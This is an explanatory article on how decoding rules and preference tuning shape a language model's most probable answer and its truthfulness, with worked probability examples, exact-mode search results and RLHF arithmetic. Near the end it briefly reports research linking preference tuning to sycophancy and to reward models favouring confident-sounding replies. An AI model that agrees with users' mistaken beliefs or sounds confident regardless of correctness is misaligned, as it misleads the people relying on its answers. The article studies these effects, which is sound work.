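# Does picking a language model's most probable output make its answers more truthful?

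## How a model's probabilities become an answer

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a question, it gives every possible reply some probability, and a separate procedure, the decoding rule, uses those probabilities to produce the one reply that the user reads. Some decoding rules stay close to the most probable text, and others draw at random. Common advice for getting facts from a model is to set its "temperature", the main control over this randomness, to zero, so that it always produces the most probable words. This advice assumes that the most probable words are also the most truthful. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) describes a temperature of zero as conventional wisdom for companies that use models to answer questions from their own documents.

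### Tokens and the chain rule

Models work in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. At each step the network takes in the question $x$ and the tokens so far, $w_{<t}$, and computes one score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

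$$P(v \mid x, w_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The probability of a whole reply then follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid x, w_{<t})$$

An end marker closes every finished reply, so stopping has a probability too. Each extra token multiplies the reply's probability by a number no greater than one, so long replies have tiny probabilities even when every token is very likely. For example, a hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.00003. The complete reply with the highest probability is called the mode. Finding it by listing every candidate is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{470}$ texts of a hundred tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*).

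A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, so a high probability means that a text is typical of that body. Aboulalaâ points out that no term in the training objective refers to the world. Most models that the public uses have also gone through preference tuning, which trains them further towards replies that people prefer, or that a second network trained on people's ratings scores highly. This changes which reply is most probable.

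### The common decoding rules

The simplest rule is to draw each token at random with the probability the model gives it, append it, and repeat. The chance of getting any complete reply is then its chain-rule probability. This rule is the natural baseline for everything else.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step:

$$w_t = \arg\max_v P(v \mid x, w_{<t})$$

Greedy decoding involves no randomness, but it is not guaranteed to find the mode, the single most probable output. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Tokens* that it can miss a very likely word that follows a less likely one.

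Beam search reduces that risk by carrying $k$ partial replies at once. At each step it extends all of them by one token, keeps the $k$ with the highest total log-probability, and at the end returns the best finished reply. It usually finds a more probable text than greedy decoding does, though still with no guarantee of the mode. Because every token lowers the total, raw beam search leans towards short replies. Implementations often correct for this by dividing the score by a power of the length:

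$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{n^{\alpha}} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid x, w_{<t})$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.6 to 1.0 as the usual range for $\alpha$. With the correction on, the search no longer targets the most probable output.

Temperature keeps the random draw but reshapes the probabilities first. It raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales:

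$$P_T(v) = \frac{P(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u P(u)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of $T=1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Temperatures below 1 shift probability toward the likely tokens, and as $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 flatten the probabilities.

At any temperature above zero, every token in the vocabulary has some chance of being selected. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a reply of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and all later text then builds on it. Truncation sampling addresses this by discarding unlikely tokens before the draw and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so it keeps fewer tokens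 when the probability is concentrated on a few and more when it is spread out. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

A "mode-seeking" rule, such as greedy decoding, beam search or low temperature, favours high-probability replies more than sampling directly from the model's probabilities does. Users cannot always choose which rule to use. Aboulalaâ reports that several leading models in 2026 accept only the default sampling settings.

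### A tree small enough to work by hand

A hypothetical model can open its reply to "What is the capital of Australia?" in only three ways: "It's" with probability 0.50, "Sydney" with 0.27 and "Canberra" with 0.23. If it opens with a city, the reply ends there. After "It's", it adds "Melbourne" (0.44), "Canberra" (0.42) or "Sydney" (0.14) and stops. By the chain rule, the probability of each of the five possible replies is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

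| Complete reply | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Canberra | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| It's Melbourne | 0.50 × 0.44 | 0.22 |
| It's Canberra | 0.50 × 0.42 | 0.21 |
| It's Sydney | 0.50 × 0.14 | 0.07 |

Greedy decoding picks "It's" and then "Melbourne", which gives the third most probable reply. The most probable reply, the mode, is "Sydney". But two of the five replies mean Canberra, the correct answer, and their combined probability is 0.44, compared with 0.34 for Sydney and 0.22 for Melbourne. Canberra is therefore the most probable meaning, although neither greedy decoding nor choosing the most probable text returns it.

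The step from texts to meanings is a sum. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, write the probability of a meaning $c$ as the total over all the strings $s$ that express it:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

The next table shows how often each rule would produce each city. Beam search here keeps two partial replies and has no length correction.

| Answer | Plain draw | T = 0.5 | Top-p, p = 0.7 | Beam search | Greedy |
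|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 44% | 44% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Sydney | 34% | 23% | 35% | 100% | 0% |
| Melbourne | 22% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 100% |

Halving the temperature leaves the right answer's probability unchanged and moves probability from one wrong city to the other. Top-p does worse, because it discards "Canberra" as an opening token, and the right answer drops from the most likely of the three to the least likely. Full length correction ($\alpha = 1$) would change the beam search result from "Sydney" to "It's Melbourne". The numbers were chosen to produce these results, and relabelling the cities would make greedy decoding or beam search right every time. Under any labelling, "the model's most probable answer" is ambiguous until someone specifies whether it means the most probable tokens, text or meaning.

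Real models show the same effect. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) asked GPT-3, a 2020 base model from OpenAI, for the most populous nation in North America, with "USA" and "Canada" as the options. GPT-3 gave "USA" the higher probability. When "U.S. of A." replaced "USA", "Canada" got the higher probability, because few people write "U.S. of A.". Different wordings of the same answer share a fixed amount of probability, so an answer with many wordings can lose to an answer with only one.

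*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that in a multiple-choice setting, the competition cannot change the winner if the total probability on strings outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In the tree, with "Sydney" and "Canberra" as the options, the gap is 0.04 and the outside strings hold 0.50, so the condition fails. A plain draw avoids this problem because it returns each meaning in proportion to its total probability. Minimum Bayes risk decoding and majority voting use this property, comparing many draws to try to recover the most probable meaning.

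### What counts as a truthful answer

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) count an answer as truthful if and only if it avoids asserting a false statement, where "false" means false of the real world, not merely false according to some tradition. The definition applies to the text, regardless of whether the model in some sense "knew" better. They accept the awkward consequence that a model that replies "No comment" to everything is perfectly truthful, so they score informativeness separately. The best model they tested in 2021 gave true answers to 58% of their questions, but answers that were both true and informative to only 21%. A human participant scored 94% and 87%, respectively.

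For questions with one right answer, graders usually mark each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, attempted accuracy is the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and the abstention rate is the share of all questions not attempted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and left 1% unanswered. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and left 52% unanswered. The older model has slightly higher accuracy, but its attempted accuracy is about 24%, compared with 46% for the newer model.

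The phrase "hallucination rate" is confusing because sources define it differently. OpenAI uses it for the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark paper on factual recall across domains, uses it for the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model does not know the answer to. Under the second definition, the same two models score about 99% and 33% if every question without a correct reply counts as unknown.

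Leaving out abstentions can also make a model look better than it is. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a released model that its makers had trained for factuality. The model's SimpleQA score rose from 2.00 to 5.71 on a metric that excludes refusals, but it declined to answer most of the questions.

Long replies need a different unit. Evaluators split the text into separate claims and check each against evidence. If a reply makes $T$ claims (here a count, not a temperature) and the evidence supports $S$ of them, Amatya and colleagues define

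$$\text{precision} = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad \text{recall at } K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

and F1@K as the harmonic mean of the two, where $K$ is a fixed number of claims that a full answer ought to reach. With $K = 20$, a biography of five claims, all supported, has precision 1.00, recall 0.25 and F1 0.40. A biography of thirty claims with 24 supported has precision 0.80, recall 1.00 and F1 0.89. Which of them is more truthful depends on whether the reader minds errors or omissions more.

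These formulas don't measure whether a claim is relevant to the question. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that answered at length. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures recall by collecting the facts a good answer should contain and counting how many the reply covers. Papers also differ in how they score refusals. Amatya and colleagues give a long-form reply with no claims a precision of zero, whereas *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts it as correct, so a decoding rule that produced more refusals would score worse on the first measure and better on the second.

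A reply is faithful to a supplied document if it agrees with that document, so a faithful summary of a mistaken report repeats the mistake. Being good at this also doesn't make a model good at recalling facts from memory. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on answering factual questions without sources and 36.2% on staying within a given document, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 62.1%.

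A model fabricates when it gives a specific answer to a question that has no answer or that it has no basis for answering. Roig, who works for the AI vendor Kamiwaza, measured fabrication by generating documents from a known database, then asking about entities that appear nowhere in the documents or details that particular documents leave out. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, fabricated answers to 53% of these questions, though it correctly answered 90% of the ordinary questions about single documents.

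### Why one rule can help on one measure and hurt on another

"I don't know" is also a string with a probability, and a decoding rule treats it like any other. Suppose a model asked for an obscure person's birthday gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.30 and spreads the other 0.70 evenly over ten dates, one of them right. Sampling from these probabilities gives the right date 7% of the time, a wrong date 63% of the time and "I don't know" 30% of the time. Picking the most probable reply gives "I don't know" every time, which removes all the errors and all the correct answers. If some probability moved from the other replies to one wrong date, raising its probability to 0.35, picking the most probable reply would give that wrong date every time.

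Probable replies tend to be short, so a decoding rule that strongly favors them may produce fewer claims, which can raise precision but lower recall.

Roig found such a split across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of them, but the lowest fabrication in only 42, just under half. The accuracy differences were mostly small, with around two percentage points between the best and worst temperature at the shortest document length. Even so, the claim that temperature zero is more factual is incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

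When each question has one correct answer and differences in wording are ignored, sampling from the model's probabilities has an expected accuracy equal to the average probability of the correct answer. Always choosing the most probable answer is right only on the questions where the correct answer is the most probable one. For example, suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers each. If the correct answer has probability 0.6 on 60 of them and 0.4 on the other 40, sampling gets 52 right on average, and choosing the most probable answer gets 60. If the correct answer instead has probability 0.6 on only 40 questions and 0.4 on the other 60, sampling gets 48 right on average, and choosing the most probable answer gets 40.

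## What the single most probable output looks like

A language model's most probable output is often not an answer, and in those cases choosing it makes no sense. When researchers searched models for this output, called the mode, they frequently found an empty reply. This means the model gives a higher probability to stopping before the first word than to any particular text it could write. Other modes copy the question. How much this matters to someone who wants a fact depends on why it happens, and researchers disagree about the cause.

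### How to find the exact mode

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to identify the mode without checking every possible text. Each added token lowers a text's probability, so a partial text is always more probable than anything that begins with it. Suppose the search already has a complete text with log-probability $\gamma$. If

$$\log P(w_1,\dots,w_t \mid x) < \gamma$$

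then no continuation of $w_1,\dots,w_t$ can be the mode, and the search can drop that whole branch.

The search takes its first value of $\gamma$ from a complete text found by beam search. It then works depth-first, extending one partial text as far as it can before backing up to try another. Whenever it reaches a complete text that scores above $\gamma$, it raises $\gamma$ to that score. It tries the end marker first at every step, so $\gamma$ tends to rise early. When no branches remain, the best text found is certain to be the mode.

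In the example of Australia's capital, the search could start from the greedy reply, "It's Melbourne", which has probability 0.22. "Sydney" is also a complete reply and has probability 0.27, so it becomes the best reply found so far. "Canberra" is less probable, at 0.23. The opening "It's" has probability 0.50, so the search has to explore its three continuations, but these produce replies with probabilities of only 0.22, 0.21 and 0.07, which proves that "Sydney" is the mode.

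The computation needed to find the most probable output, or mode, varies widely. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) found the mode for about half of their test sentences within 1,000 runs of the network, but some sentences took around 100,000. The search is fastest when the mode is fairly probable, because it can discard partial outputs as soon as they become less probable than the best complete output found so far.

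### Empty translations and looping stories

Stahlberg and Byrne ran their search on a system that translated 2,169 English sentences into German using a Transformer, the network design that most language models use. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. The most probable translations scored only 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, while beam search with ten partial texts scored 30.3. Neither greedy decoding nor that beam search ever returned an empty translation, but only because they failed to find the most probable one. Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of sentences with ten partial texts and for 53.6% with a hundred.

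Other designs had the same problem. The most probable output was empty for 47.7% of source sentences with a recurrent network, 41.2% with a convolutional one and 25.8% with a larger, highly optimised Transformer. This happened more often with longer source sentences, and with almost every one of more than 40 tokens.

In open-ended writing, the more familiar failure is repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI base model from that year, the opening of a news story about unicorns that speak English. Using beam search with 32 partial texts, the model repeated the name of the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México over and over. A feedback loop partly explains this. Each time a phrase is repeated, the model becomes more likely to repeat it again, and this held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even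 randomly chosen ones. Aboulalaâ (2026) still describes greedy decoding and beam search as prone to loops.

A loop is usually not the most probable output, though. When Holtzman and colleagues widened the beam to 64 or more, GPT-2 Large and the larger GPT-2 XL stopped immediately after the prompt. Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, also saw repetition fall as beams widened, in German-to-English models that received varying proportions of the source sentence. A narrow search can get caught in a loop by choosing one likely token after another, while a more thorough search finds the even more probable option of stopping.

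### Exact modes of LLaMA and its descendants

The largest models with known exact modes date from 2023. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) reduced the memory needed to search for the mode and ran the search on five models. (MAP, or maximum a posteriori, is the field's name for decoding by the mode.) Three of the five were LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta with seven billion parameters, and two versions of it, Alpaca and Guanaco, which had further training on examples of instructions and full responses.

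| Model | Input | Empty modes | Other degenerate modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese sentences to translate into English | 57.7% | None reported |
| GPT-2 (345M), further trained on stories | Four sentences of a story, to add a fifth | 28.7% | None reported |
| LLaMA-7B | 1,000 instructions and questions | 70.7% | Repeats the prompt |
| Alpaca | The same 1,000 | 16% | A placeholder for "no output" (46 prompts) |
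| Guanaco | The same 1,000 | 7.7% | Repeats a piece of the prompt |

Training on full responses made empty modes much rarer but didn't eliminate bad modes. If we count Alpaca's placeholder as an empty reply, which seems reasonable, about a fifth of its modes are empty.

Users who sample from these models would hardly ever see an empty reply. LLaMA-7B typically gave it a probability of about 0.00011, so plain sampling would return it roughly once in 9,000 tries. It is still the most probable output on most prompts, because every other complete text is even less probable.

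No study appears to have searched for the exact mode of any newer or larger model. Yoshida and colleagues lacked the resources to search the largest public models of 2023, and it is unknown whether the leading models of 2026 have empty modes.

### Why a good model can have a bad mode

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the models for the empty translations. In their view, a system that ranks an empty string first has failed to learn that a translation must carry over the content of the source. They suspected that the models were inherently biased towards short outputs. Other researchers they cite had pointed to poorly calibrated probabilities, or to the training objective, which may understate how much better a correct translation is than a shorter one.

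Model error is hard to test for directly because nobody knows the true probabilities of human sentences. Kulikov, Welleck and Cho (2021) avoided this problem in *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* by inventing a language. It had seven tokens and about 12 million possible texts, each at most ten tokens long, and they assigned every text a true probability. They trained small recurrent networks on samples from this language and measured how far down a network's ranking of texts they had to go to find all the texts with the highest true probabilities.

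The networks did worst when the true probabilities combined regular patterns with arbitrary exceptions, a mixture meant to resemble real data. So model error can distort the mode. But some of the distortion arose before training, because the training sample imperfectly reflected which texts were most probable.

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) questioned whether it is fair to judge a model by its most probable output. They drew 1,000 translations per sentence from their systems. On ordinary test sentences, the distinct translations together accounted for only 7% to 9% of the total probability between English and German, and less than 1% between English and Nepali or Sinhala. For nearly half of the English-to-German test sentences, all 1,000 translations were different. An empty translation appeared at least once for between 3% and 33% of test sentences, depending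 on the language pair, and in those cases it appeared 1.2 times on average.

The random draws also resembled human translations fairly well in length and word choice, while beam search usually produced text that was too short. Eikema and Aziz concluded that the most probable translation has so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary. They recommended minimum Bayes risk decoding instead.

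A biased coin shows that the most probable outcome can be unrepresentative. Yoshida's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Making the Most of your Model*, uses a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Over 100 flips, the single most probable sequence is 100 heads, but its probability is only $0.6^{100} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{-23}$, so in practice nobody will ever see it. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, at $0.6^{60} \times 0.4^{40} \approx 5.9 \times 10^{-30}$. But there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ sequences with exactly 60 heads, and the number of heads lands between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time.

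Information theorists use the term "typical set" for the outcomes whose probability per step is close to the average. Aboulalaâ places ordinary writing in this set because real text contains some surprising words, and a text made entirely of the most probable ones carries almost no information.

However, this argument shows only that the mode is unusual, and unusual text isn't necessarily bad. A mode made of the most common words might be a dull but accurate translation. The argument therefore doesn't explain why the mode is so often empty.

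### How a little noise takes over the mode

Yoshida and colleagues propose an explanation that works even if the model has learned its training data perfectly. Suppose that an input has $N$ good outputs, all equally probable. In a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples, some fault replaces the good output with one of $M$ bad ones, also equally probable. Each good output then has probability $(1-\epsilon)/N$ and each bad one has $\epsilon/M$. The mode is bad when

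$$\frac{\epsilon}{M} > \frac{1-\epsilon}{N}, \qquad \text{which rearranges to} \qquad \epsilon > \frac{M}{M+N}$$

A simple three-part sentence might have 20 valid translations. Against 10 bad outputs, the threshold is 10/30, so the mode stays good until a third of the data is bad. Now take the abstract of a scientific paper, which might have $2^{100}$ valid versions. The threshold becomes

$$\frac{10}{10 + 2^{100}} \approx 7.9 \times 10^{-30}$$

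If even one training example in a trillion were bad, a perfect model's most probable output would be bad. Random sampling from that model would produce a bad output only once in a trillion draws.

A bad output can be the single most probable one because bad outputs are always the same few strings, while the probability of good outputs is spread over many different ones. For example, there is only one empty string and only one exact copy of any given input.

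Real training data contain such faults. Yoshida examined the German-English part of Europarl, a collection of European Parliament texts widely used to train translation systems. In 0.39% of its 1.9 million pairs, the German side has text but the English side is empty. At that noise rate and with $M = 1$, a perfect model would rank the empty translation first for any sentence with more than about 255 equally probable translations. Eight independent choices between two wordings are enough to give a sentence 256 translations.

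The noise explanation also accounts for a puzzling result from MarianMT. The mode was empty more often for longer Chinese sentences, even though the probability of an empty translation fell with length. The number of good translations grows roughly exponentially with length, so the probability of each one shrinks exponentially. The probability of the empty translation fell only moderately, so it more often exceeded that of any single good translation.

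Although the argument shows that noise could produce bad modes without any model error, it doesn't rule out model error in real systems. The story data were much cleaner than translation data, yet GPT-2 still gave an empty ending a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000. Yoshida and colleagues count that as a definite model error, and suspect that training on stories had not fully overwritten what GPT-2 had learned earlier about where a text ends. The formula also assumes that all good outputs are equally probable. When some are more probable than others, the noise has to make a bad output more probable than the most probable good one, so the true threshold is higher than the formula gives.

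Another kind of noise spoils random draws but not the mode. Suppose a model has learned from 100-word stories in which each word has an independent 1 in 10 chance of being misspelled. Its random draws will contain ten errors on average, and only about 1 in 38,000 will have none ($0.9^{100} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-5}$). (Yoshida and colleagues give this figure as $10^{-100}$, which is actually the chance that every word has an error.) But the correct spelling of each word is at least nine times as probable as any one misspelling, so the mode has no errors.

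The same logic should apply to facts. If a model's wrong answers are scattered over many possibilities, the most probable output won't be one of them. But a falsehood that the training data repeat in the same words can become the most probable output, like the empty string in Europarl.

### Modes of a fixed length

If the mode really were arbitrary, ruling out the empty reply should just expose some other piece of junk. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching for the most probable output of exactly $L$ tokens:

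$$\arg\max_{w} P(w \mid x, |w| = L)$$

One Chinese headline reported that a bomb at a Thai tourist site had killed four people. MarianMT's most probable output was an empty translation, with a probability of about 0.00037. The most probable 4-token translation was "Four people died", and the most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." The 12-token translation was a good one, and it was only about five times less probable than the empty one, at about 0.00007.

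The most probable output of a given length was often a fragment when that length was too short for the content, but with enough room it was nearly always fluent and on topic. All 30 story endings in a random sample were grammatical and relevant. These results count against Eikema and Aziz's view that the most probable output is arbitrary when its probability is low, because these outputs have very low probabilities too. They suggest that often relatively few bad outputs are more probable than good text.

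Yoshida and colleagues searched only up to 12 tokens, because the search takes much more computation as length increases. There were also exceptions. For a sentence about Tata Steel selling a factory, MarianMT's most probable 10-token translation was "Chargé d'affaires a.i.", a diplomatic title.

Even when the most probable output is fluent, its facts can also depend on its length. In one story, a girl was choosing a puppy at a farm with lots of beagles. The most probable 9-token ending was "Kaylee picked a beagle puppy", but the most probable 8-token ending was "Kaylee picked a black lab".

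A simpler remedy is the length correction often used in beam search. When Stahlberg and Byrne ran exact search with full correction ($\alpha = 1$) on about half of their test set, the translations were roughly the right length. They scored 36.4 BLEU, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. Exact search restricted to the length of the human translation scored 37.9, but a real system wouldn't know that length in advance.

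Controlling length alone can't fix LLaMA-7B's outputs, because a copied prompt can be as long as a proper answer. Yoshida and colleagues instead trained a classifier to predict, from a partial reply, whether the finished reply would score well on a reward model, a network that estimates how people would rate a reply. They added the classifier's log-probability to the usual beam search score. On 248 prompts, human raters preferred the new outputs 55.0% of the time and those from ordinary beam search 30.5%. The raters judged overall preference, so the result is only weak evidence about factual accuracy.

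### What this means for short factual answers

The most useful result for truthfulness is that most of the prompts for which LLaMA-7B's mode was not empty were factual questions with a single answer. The mode was "Gmail" for a prompt asking the name of Google's email service, and "Goatfish" for one asking whether a goat or a goatfish is a species of fish. The prompts that gave Alpaca and Guanaco empty modes were mostly open-ended, such as a request for a workout routine.

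The noise calculation predicts this because, when a question has one natural short answer, the probability isn't split among billions of alternatives. LLaMA-7B gave "Gmail" a probability of only about 0.6%, but that is more than 50 times its typical probability for an empty reply. If a single wording of the right answer had 30% of the probability among good outputs, one bad string would need to replace about 23% of the training examples to become more probable.

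Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar compared translation and grammar correction using the same network design for both. A sentence has many valid translations but few valid grammar corrections. Translation quality peaked with a beam of 4 and then dropped sharply, while grammar correction quality levelled off after a beam of 10. With beams wider than 10, beam search found the most probable output for every grammar test sentence, and these outputs were not too short. On average, the grammar model gave 40% of its probability to its most probable output.

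The empty translations and looping stories are therefore weak evidence against picking the most probable output when a question has one short answer. They are more relevant when the answer needs explaining. "When is an object considered a planet?" and "What is the purpose of a shot clock in basketball?" are both factual questions, but there are many ways to word a good reply, and LLaMA-7B's most probable output was empty for both. Even for short answers, the most probable output can be useless without being empty. In a random sample of ten non-empty ones from LLaMA-7B, two repeated the whole prompt and a third just listed the names the question had asked it to classify.

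A well-formed mode can also be false. Yoshida and colleagues print ten randomly chosen non-empty modes from Guanaco, the model with the fewest empty ones, and four contradict the reference answers. One wrong answer is that Daft Punk, which broke up in 2021, is still together. Another is that "Apache" by the Shadows was the first British instrumental to top the US charts, but the reference answer is "Telstar" by the Tornados. Alpaca's mode for that question has the same error, in a complete, fluent sentence that had a probability of about 15% under the model.

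## How preference tuning changes the most probable answer

Unlike Alpaca and Guanaco, most models the public uses have gone through preference tuning, which can change a model's most probable answer. Whether the new answer is more truthful depends on which answers people reward.

### What the training aims for

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first show people pairs of replies and record which one they prefer. They then train a reward model to give each reply $y$ a score $r(y)$, so that the scores predict the preferences. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that people prefer reply $a$ to reply $b$ with probability

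$$p = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

Finally, developers adjust the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the tuned one, the training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the tuned probabilities have moved from the starting ones. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this movement is penalised. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the language model directly to the preferences without a reward model, but it has the same optimum.

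That optimum has a simple form. Define a new set of probabilities

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes them sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log \pi^*(y) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective cancels the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms and leaves

$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

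The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is another KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best tuned model is $\pi^*$, which multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

### How a small majority becomes near-certainty

The constant $Z$ drops out when we compare two replies. Under the Bradley-Terry model $e^{r(a)-r(b)} = p/(1-p)$, so

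$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses this result to explain why tuned models give such uniform replies. The paper gives the usual range of $\beta$ as 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

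Suppose a base model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" equal probability as the capital of Australia, and 60% of raters prefer "Canberra". With $\beta = 0.1$, the tuned odds are $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ to 1 in favor of "Canberra", so the tuned model gives that answer about 98% of the time. The next table repeats this calculation for other majorities, with the same equal starting probabilities.

| Raters who prefer the answer | Tuned probability, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
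|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At $\beta = 1$, the model would reproduce the raters' split. At the values developers use, tuning has the same effect as sampling from that split at a temperature of $\beta$. Even a plain random draw from a well-tuned model therefore favors the answer most raters prefer more strongly than the raters' split does.

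The preference can also override what the base model learned. If 60% of raters prefer "Sydney", perhaps because they believe it, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the tuned model's most probable answer becomes "Sydney" unless the base model made "Canberra" more than 58 times as likely. Tuning would turn a base model that gives the right answer 98% of the time into one that gives the wrong answer 54% of the time.

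The same arithmetic suggests that preference tuning can stop an empty reply from being the most probable output. Suppose an empty reply starts at a probability of 0.00011, as was typical of LLaMA-7B, and a good reply starts at $10^{-20}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the good reply becomes more probable than the empty one once its reward is higher by $0.1 \times \ln(1.1 \times 10^{16}) \approx 3.7$, which corresponds to raters preferring it in about 98% of comparisons. Raters probably do prefer it that often, but the prediction remains untested, and real training only approximates the optimum.

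### Do raters reward truth?

Sharpening is useful if rater disagreement is mostly noise. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in one widely used preference dataset, and that much of this may be random error. If so, amplifying the majority cancels out individual mistakes, as a vote does. If 60% of raters can identify the true answer and the rest are guessing, a model that gives the true answer 98% of the time is more accurate than its raters.

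But the raters may all tend to make the same errors. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) links RLHF to sycophancy, where a model agrees with the user's beliefs whether or not they are right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier work which found that reward models often favour confident-sounding replies regardless of correctness. More raters wouldn't cancel out such a bias, and a small $\beta$ would amplify it.

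One such bias is what Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They argue that people prefer familiar text because it is easier to process. They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness score, so that correctness could not explain a difference in helpfulness. Under both base models they tried, the reply with the higher per-token probability tended to get the higher helpfulness score.

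To see what this does to tuning, write the reward as a true part plus a bonus for typical text:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The fitted $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, each give or take 0.07. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

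Among replies of equal true quality, only the power $\gamma$ changes their relative probabilities, and any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ larger than one. This is the same as lowering the base model's temperature, except that it acts on whole replies instead of single tokens. With $\gamma = 5$, two equally good replies that started at 60% and 40% would end at 88% and 12%.

The data support the sign of the effect better than its size. Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to log-probability per token, but the formula uses the total log-probability of the reply, so their 0.57 can't be used directly as a value of $\gamma$. The correctness scores also came from raters, who will score a true answer and a common misconception as equally correct when they can't tell which is true. Typicality bias would then favour whichever is more common in the training text.

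Tuning doesn't erase the less typical answers, and a different prompt can bring them back. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several replies with a probability for each, a technique they call verbalized sampling. When simply asked to name a US state, tuned models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to each state's frequency in a large training corpus. In creative writing, the technique raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

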